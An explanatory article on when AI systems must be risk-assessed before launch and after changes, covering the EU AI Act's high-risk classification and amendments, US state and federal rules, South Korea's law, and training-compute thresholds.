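# When AI Systems Must Be Risk-Assessed Before Launch, and What Happens When They Change Later

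## What a risk-assessment trigger is and what it sets off

A risk assessment of an AI system is a written account of the harm the system could do, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what its maker or user has done about it. The European Union, several US states and the Canadian government require one before some AI systems go on sale or into use, though most systems never need one. The trigger is the legal test for whether a system needs an assessment, and when.

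The main reason for assessing only some systems is that a long file on every spam filter would take up engineers' and inspectors' time and protect almost nobody. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on the EU law of that name, classes most AI systems as limited or no risk. The law, in force since August 2024, therefore keeps its heaviest pre-launch duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these are only systems that pose a significant risk to health and safety or have an adverse impact on fundamental rights. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

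The alternative, waiting for harm and punishing whoever caused it, works badly when nobody sees the harm. According to the Commission's overview, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person who loses out on a job or a public benefit may struggle to show unfair treatment. Waiting also works badly when even one case is too many. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most heavily trained models, covers "catastrophic risk". The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the threshold as one incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property.

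The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the Act's definitions, describes risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Before any harm has appeared, nobody knows either quantity without studying the system, and the trigger has to settle whether that study is required. Lawmakers therefore rely on proxies for risk that are easy to establish at launch, such as the use the seller advertises, the amount of computing that went into training, or the developer's revenue, though these proxies can be wrong.

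### Models, systems and the people who answer for them

A model is a trained network, made up of a large set of numbers called parameters, that turns an input into an output. A system is the product a company builds around one or more models, and the same model can be used in thousands of systems. Besides the models, a system includes the interface, the data it draws on, the filters, and whatever happens to the output afterwards.

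The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many distinct kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "model" on its own, so a small single-purpose model comes under the high-risk rules only through the system that contains it.

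The provider is whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under their own name, for money or free. The deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work. One company can be both, such as a bank that builds a scoring tool for its own loan desk. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, deployers, distributors and others can take on a provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, or if they change a system or its purpose enough.

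Engineers have their own terms for building and changing a model. Pre-training is the first and usually by far the largest stage, in which the model's parameters are adjusted using a huge body of data. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training, with less data, that gives an existing model a speciality or a manner. Retraining means running the training again for a system already in use, typically because the old data no longer describe the world. Repurposing means putting an existing system to a new use. It may involve no training at all, but the people affected and the harm a mistake does to them can change completely even if every parameter stays the same. The Act defines none of these terms. Its own term for a change that matters, "substantial modification", doesn't correspond to any one of them, so a developer can't tell from the engineering term alone whether a change meets the legal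 definition.

### The parts of a trigger

Two laws can agree on one part of a trigger and differ on all the others, so it helps to take the thing apart:

1. The thing tested, which may be a model, a system, a use or the company behind it.
2. The test, for instance whether a use appears on a statutory list or whether training took more than a set amount of computing.
3. The moment at which the test applies, usually some version of launch.
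4. Who must act.
5. The document that has to exist afterwards.
6. What reopens the question once the system is out.

For example, a software firm might build a credit-scoring tool that turns a person's payment record and income into a number, and a bank might license it to help decide on consumer loans.

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes an exception for fraud detection. Under the draft examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a tool like this one is clearly on the list. In these examples, classification depends mainly on how a system is used, not on its technique. A system that sorts the same bank's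 customers for marketing is not covered, provided the sorting plays no part in judging creditworthiness. Neither is a system that only values collateral, or one that watches for early signs of default after the bank has lent the money. A credit agency's score is covered even when the agency passes it to someone else, who then decides about housing or a phone contract.

For the software firm, the moment comes when it first supplies the tool on the EU market or hands it to the bank for first use. Before then, the firm must decide whether the tool is high-risk, a decision supervised by a national market surveillance authority. If it is, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, credit-scoring tools are assessed through internal control, with no outside body involved.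 The company that would pay for an assessment therefore also decides whether one is required, carries it out and declares the result. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later for credit scoring and most other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, deployers of credit-scoring systems, including the bank, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use one. The same tool therefore has two assessments, one by the software firm and one by the bank, and different events require them to be redone or updated. The firm needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The bank must update its assessment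 when it "considers" that something in it has changed or gone out of date, which leaves much to the bank's judgment.

### What goes into the documents

Most risk assessments cover what the system is for, who could be harmed by its mistakes, what testing found, which safeguards exist and who monitors it after launch. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the details required for a high-risk system. The scoring tool's provider has to describe where the training data came from and how it selected and cleaned them, what it assumed about the people the tool will score, how accurate the tool is overall and for specific groups, and which unintended outcomes it can foresee. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. The file also identifies the version and how it relates to earlier ones, describes any changes the provider has planned in advance, and records relevant changes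 over the system's life. Article 11 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces, requires the provider to prepare this file before launch and keep it current.

A conformity assessment uses that file to check only whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The idea comes from product safety, and the requirements are the same throughout the EU.

An impact assessment starts with the people on whom an organisation is about to use the system. The bank has to describe its lending process, how long and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect and what specific harm they face. It must also set out how staff will oversee the tool and what the bank will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain. The software firm could write little of this, because it depends on how the bank lends. The bank then reports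 the results to the market surveillance authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows the bank to cross-refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same information. EU privacy law already requires that assessment for some uses of personal data.

Far fewer organisations have to do this assessment than use high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that sorts CVs with a high-risk system. The journal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that for public bodies the duty is a minimum that member states may raise, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised and mainly serve the free circulation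 of products. If so, a benefits agency in one country could face a stricter assessment than one in a neighbouring country for the same product.

A frontier-model transparency report is a public disclosure about a model, and it doesn't have to address a particular customer or setting. Under SB 53, a developer must publish the report on its website before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law firm ZwillGen lists the basic contents, which include the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and mitigation measures, which developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include.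 No state body has to approve the report. Because it covers catastrophic risks, a report could be complete and honest without addressing whether a lender's score, built on the same model, is unfair to the self-employed.

### A snapshot of something that keeps changing

Each of these documents describes a system as it stood on a particular day. Suppose the bank starts using its scoring tool in January. In March the software firm retrains it on a year of new repayment data. In June the firm swaps in a newer language model to read applicants' bank statements. In September the bank raises the score it requires for a loan, and by winter a sister company is using the same score to choose tenants. The January file no longer quite matches the tool, though none of these changes looked much like a launch. The provider's duty to keep its file current helps anyone who reads it, but updating a description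 is much less thorough than testing the system again.

A rule for reopening the assessment can fail by missing a change that makes the system more dangerous, or by requiring a new assessment for a harmless change. A missed change harms borrowers, who may never find out. A needless assessment costs the provider money and delays its work. It can also harm borrowers, because a firm has a reason to put off fixing a known fault if every update restarts the process.

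At first launch, too, a trigger can cover systems that don't warrant assessment or miss systems that do, and lawmakers have worried about both errors. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a part whose job is to prevent danger or whose failure causes it, because the old wording could have covered more systems than the risk justified. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) raise the opposite concern, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Moving a threshold up or down reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better proxy for risk or more knowledge of what a given change did, and someone has to pay for that knowledge.

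### When the EU duties begin

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025.

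The regulation gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament's timeline confirms that the standards were late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

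The amended Act also has a grace period. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit was lawfully sold before the duties start, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A firm that sells its scoring tool to a first bank in November 2027 can therefore sell it to other banks in 2029 without a conformity assessment, provided the design has not changed significantly. The duties, including the assessment, would apply from the tool's first significant redesign.

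## Triggers based on what a system is used for

The AI Act classes the credit-scoring tool as high-risk because of the job it does. The firm that sells it works out the classification by taking four questions in order:

1. Does the software meet the Act's definition of an AI system?
2. Is it a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and do those laws require third-party assessment of the product? (Article 6(1))
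3. If not, does its intended purpose include a use on the Annex III list? (Article 6(2))
4. If it does, does an exception apply? (Article 6(3))

If the answer to question 2 is yes, the system is high-risk and no exception applies, because the exceptions cover only systems that would be high-risk under Annex III.

Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with worked examples. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), lists 23 July as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft predates the July 2026 amendments, which changed some of the wording it interprets.

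### Software, products and safety components

The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules people wrote. A points table that a bank's credit officers drew up to score applicants would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even if it rejected exactly the same people as a trained model.

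The product route starts with Annex I, a list of EU safety laws covering toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and many other products. An AI system can be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one. Under the European Commission draft, a part whose failure would create danger counts as a safety component, regardless of what its provider intended.

The draft uses home heating as an example. A system that tunes combustion in a gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only learns when the household likes the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. Most smart home appliances fall outside the category for the same reason.

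The July amendments put much of this reasoning into the Act itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows a new paragraph that excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency, and another that overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The override doesn't mention property, although the definition of a safety component still does. An efficiency tool whose failure could wreck equipment without hurting anyone is therefore a hard case, and the draft guidelines, which predate the amendments, don't resolve it.

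The product containing the safety component must also be one for which safety law requires third-party conformity assessment. Some safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official technical standards, but under the Commission's draft, an AI component remains high-risk even if the manufacturer chooses that option. The European Union regulation that amended the Act confirms that high-risk AI inside a product doesn't oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor where safety law offers a choice. A toy can therefore contain high-risk AI without any outside body examining it. Under the amendments, products no longer meet the condition if they need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

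*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amending regulation moved the machinery law to a different part of Annex I to avoid overlapping rules. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that part. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its cell still fits the high-risk description, but its detailed requirements have to come through machinery law.

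### The Annex III list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Within these areas it lists 25 specific uses, which the European Commission treats as exhaustive, so a system isn't high-risk just because it operates in one of them. The education uses include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and watching for cheating in tests, but no entry covers a chatbot that tells students when the library closes.

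The credit-scoring entry is short but still leaves borderline cases. It covers "natural persons", which excludes companies. Under the draft, it also excludes an owner who personally backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary. The self-employed are harder to classify. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons, but its examples of tools outside the entry include one that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. If a plumber uses one bank account for both the business and the household, it may be impossible to separate the business data from the personal data.

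Several entries cover only public authorities and firms working on their behalf. In the Commission's view, an accounting firm that screens clients for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting for itself, so its software isn't a law-enforcement system. A firm that did similar analysis because the police had delegated the work to it would be acting on their behalf.

Whether a system matches an entry depends on the provider's stated purpose and is settled before anyone uses the system. This gives the provider a good deal of control, which the Commission's draft limits by taking into account everything the provider publishes, including contracts, usage policies and sales examples. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing promotes them. If a provider presents a product as good for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk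 uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the product's purpose, which matters most for general-purpose systems.

### The four exceptions

A system on the list escapes the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission's draft gives examples on both sides of each:

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
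| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from old cases and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

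All four conditions rest on the idea that the system shouldn't materially influence the decision. The draft is slightly awkward about how much that idea matters. It rules out any separate test of risk, so a provider that meets one condition doesn't have to show that its system is harmless. But under the draft, providers should also interpret each condition narrowly and in light of the rule about material influence. A careful provider will therefore argue both that its system meets a condition and that it doesn't materially influence the decision.

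These exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk if it is on the list. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Credit scoring is profiling, and so is most CV ranking. A customs system that rates the risk of a shipment from its route and contents doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling either. The exceptions therefore mainly cover software that handles paperwork.

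In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks a company's hiring for departures from its usual pattern loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. Without that evaluation, the tool would seem to clearly meet the third condition.

Two popular design choices don't help much. Under the draft, adding a person who approves each result has no effect on whether a use is on the list, and it matters to the exceptions only as evidence of how modest the system's task is. The other choice is to split a product into small parts. Suppose the software firm separates the module that turns an applicant's bank statements into a table. The Commission would still assess the parts together, even though converting documents looks like a narrow procedural task, because the table feeds the score and the score influences the loan. It applies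 the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions.

### Who classifies, and who can object

The provider classifies its own system. If it decides that a system on the list qualifies for an exception, it must write down its reasons before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the reasons to authorities on request. The July amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, on the ground that registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

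Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate a system's classification if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly claimed an exception. If it finds the system high-risk, it must order the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline for corrective action. A provider faces a fine if it fails to comply in time or if it misclassified the system *in order to* avoid the requirements. An honest mistake that is promptly corrected doesn't lead to a fine under that article. The system may have been in use for years before it is corrected, and the correction itself gives nothing to the people it scored.

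The duties to document and register apply to a provider that accepts its system is on the list but claims an exception. A larger gap arises earlier, when a provider reads the list narrowly and decides its system isn't on it. That provider has neither duty, and the opening words of Article 80 refer only to claims made under Article 6(3). Authorities can still investigate any AI system they have reason to think presents a risk, and anyone can complain to them. But they have to find the system without a database entry, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

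### Changing the list

The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. It can add or modify a use that falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided overall protection doesn't fall. It must review the list every year.

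When the Commission writes the list, it has to compare risks by considering factors such as how many people a system could affect, whether they can opt out, how much power the user has over them and whether anyone can reverse a bad outcome. Providers therefore don't have to weigh these factors for each system and only need to match their product to an entry.

The Commission can also change the exceptions. It may add or alter conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

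### Consequential decisions in the United States

US laws tend to cover a system based on how much it contributes to a decision about a person. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, went furthest. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. The act applied to any system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one, meaning that it assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. Coverage depended on actual use, so the act would have applied to a bank that used a marketing score to refuse loans, regardless of what use the vendor recommended.

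Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment, repeat it every year and do another within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification" becoming available. The act defined that as a deliberate change that results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Changes from a system's continued learning didn't count if they were predetermined in the initial assessment and included in the technical documentation. The EU's definition of "substantial modification" depends on whether a change was planned and whether it affects compliance or purpose. Colorado's depended on whether the change created a new risk of harm, which is closer to what matters but harder to judge without studying the change first. It also covered only discrimination, so an update that made a tool less accurate for everyone equally might not have counted.

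The Colorado act's requirements never applied, because the state replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before its start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Businesses had criticised the breadth of its risk-management and impact-assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

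The new law still starts with whether a system is used for a consequential decision. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services among the areas covered. The technology now has to "materially influence" the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summary defines it as technology that processes personal data and computes outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations. Unlike the EU definition, this one doesn't appear to require inference, so the bank's handwritten points table might count if a computer applied it.

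Colorado has kept much of its old trigger but no longer requires an impact assessment. Constangy describes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and reenacts the part of the state code that held the old act, and an intentional and substantial modification no longer reopens an assessment.

The US federal government requires assessments only for its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system with a listed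 use doesn't fit the definition. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment and complete an impact assessment, among other practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

"Principal basis" is a stricter condition than either of Colorado's. For example, a tool might rank job applicants while recruiters also read the CVs and hold interviews. The ranking could alter the outcome, so Colorado's old act would have covered the tool. The ranking probably also materially influences the outcome. Whether it is a principal basis for the decision depends on how the recruiters work in practice, and the agency that wants to use the tool is responsible for describing this. The memorandum does make clear that a system can be high-impact even with human oversight. The EU test would cover the tool regardless of how much the recruiters rely on the ranking,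 because filtering job applications is on the EU's list and ranking people is normally profiling.

### How these tests sort real systems

The best-known attempt to apply the EU test to a batch of real systems is now out of date. In March 2023, the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that works with companies on AI, classified 106 systems used in business functions such as human resources, finance and customer service. It found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the high-risk share of that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had earlier estimated 5% to 15% for AI systems in general.

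The institute worked from drafts of the law, without the final exceptions, the 2026 guidelines or the new definition of a safety component. It also didn't sample the market randomly, so the 18% is weak evidence about Europe as a whole. The 40% of unclear cases is the more useful figure, because even people with time and expertise couldn't clearly classify them. Many of those cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The Commission's draft now resolves some of the questions they raised, but others may remain.

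New York City's Local Law 144 provides evidence on what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

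In a 2024 field study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers did not call this mass disobedience, because an employer with no audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers called "null compliance", so the study could not determine how many employers broke the law.

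In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the law was being enforced. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The auditors were not issuing rulings, but the gap suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in the law's first two years, and when auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, staff failed to route three-quarters of the calls correctly.

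New York's numbers don't carry over to the EU, because New York's law concerns employers and bias audits, while the EU's high-risk rules apply mainly to providers and impose many more requirements. But the same mechanism operates in both places. The EU partly addresses the problem through its database, where a provider claiming an exception leaves a record that an inspector can check. Providers that conclude their systems aren't on the list of high-risk uses leave no such record, so for them Europe has the same problem as New York.

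### Does the use tell you the risk?

The argument for use-based triggers is that harm depends on the setting. The same language model can suggest dinner recipes or help decide an asylum claim. The number of people affected, their ability to refuse and the chance of correcting a mistake all depend on the use. A small firm can also identify a product's use before building it, and so find out early whether the idea comes with heavy duties.

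Critics object that the boundaries of a use can be unclear. The Annex III part of the Commission's draft runs to nearly 150 pages, and the sole-trader example shows that explanations can raise new questions. Defenders can reply that most ordinary cases are easy, and that guidance and rulings will reduce the number of hard ones over time. That seems right for settled uses like exam marking, but it is less convincing where the test depends on how much a system influences a decision. How much a score sways a loan officer depends on psychology and office routine, and can differ between two branches of the same bank.

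A more serious objection is that the party describing a system's use benefits from understating it. A firm can call its ranking tool "decision support", or leave lenders out of the list of intended customers. The Commission's answer is to judge the whole presentation of a product. This works well for specialised software, because a firm that disclaims lending in every document will struggle to sell to banks. It works less well for flexible software that buyers can use without being told how. The EU's refusal to let a human sign-off change the classification is easier to defend. Under New York's rules, employers benefit from saying that people make the real decision, so most employers would say it.

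A list of high-risk uses can leave out some that matter. Annex III covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car or home insurance, although a driver who needs a car for work may care more about the price of car insurance. The Commission could add car insurance if it judged the risk comparable and accepted that such insurance is an essential service. Until then, a provider of a car insurance pricing tool has no high-risk assessment to do under this entry, even if the tool treats some drivers badly. The Canadian government instead scores its automated decision systems with a questionnaire, which can pick up unexpected uses but which officials have to fill in even for routine systems.

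## Triggers based on training compute and developer size

Some AI models can draft sales emails, explain chemistry experiments and find security holes in software. A list of high-risk uses suits these models poorly because their developers can't know in advance which uses customers will want. For such models, the EU, three US states and South Korea look first at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The US states also use the developer's revenue to determine whether the developer must publish the results of a risk assessment.

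### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmark tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, therefore describes compute as a useful proxy for capability in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

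A developer can also estimate training compute before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. It has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will involve. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main run starts.

For many language models the estimate takes one line:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

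A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameter count and the token count gives an estimated training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

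A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 hours of chip time on hardware with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

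### The thresholds and what each one starts

| Rule | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP, and generates text or speech, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or designation by the Commission | Notification, model evaluation, assessment and reduction of systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity |
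| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Basic transparency report, incident reports |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | The same, plus annual revenue over $500 million | Published risk framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP plus further criteria | Risk assessment and risk management |

The EU's lower compute threshold is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose, because it performs only one task, while a model below the threshold can qualify in exceptional cases if it performs many tasks well. *EU Commission* (2025), in which the law firm Orrick compares the guidelines with an earlier working paper, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission explained the change by saying that several low-compute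 models among its original examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided weren't representative.

The new examples show why the Commission preferred compute to parameter count. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the compute threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below it.

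The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training begins. Releasing the model as open source doesn't remove the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

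A provider can dispute the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime. It can use actual or forecast benchmark scores to argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a rebuttal, because it treats them as part of managing a systemic risk that still exists. As the most advanced models improve, a provider whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP should have a stronger case each year.

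The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their wording. All three cover "foundation models" (general models trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that this figure mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110.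 That 2023 federal order, since revoked, required developers of such models to report to the government.

A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and they must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from using their models internally. A company with revenue of $400 million and a model far above the compute threshold has to publish only the basic transparency report, which doesn't have to assess how the model could be misused.

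The differences between the states are mostly administrative. New York exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research, and makes large developers file a disclosure statement and share the cost of running the scheme. Illinois also requires a statement and a fee, and from 2028 large developers there need a framework and a yearly independent audit. California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

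These laws do not cover model developers' customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. The firm that sells the credit-scoring tool would therefore have no obligations under the RAISE Act, even if its tool used the world's largest model to read bank statements.

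South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists criteria such as compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft under which a system that reached the compute threshold also had to meet criteria set by the science minister. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes from a July revision, which concern matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups.

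The Korean rule has had little effect so far. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government believed no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria when the law took effect. Epoch had already estimated that xAI's Grok-3 used more than four times the threshold compute, so either the other criteria excluded it or officials didn't accept the estimate. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000) and apply only to a company that ignores a corrective order. The government is generally postponing investigations and fines for at least the first year.

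### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, material one model produces for another to learn from. If a provider has a model write 100 practice problems and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges the parameters of several trained models, it adds up the compute that went into each.

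When counting training compute, a provider can leave out compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. For the 10^23-operation threshold, the count includes only arithmetic that directly updates the model's parameters. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, although low-precision arithmetic uses fewer computing resources.

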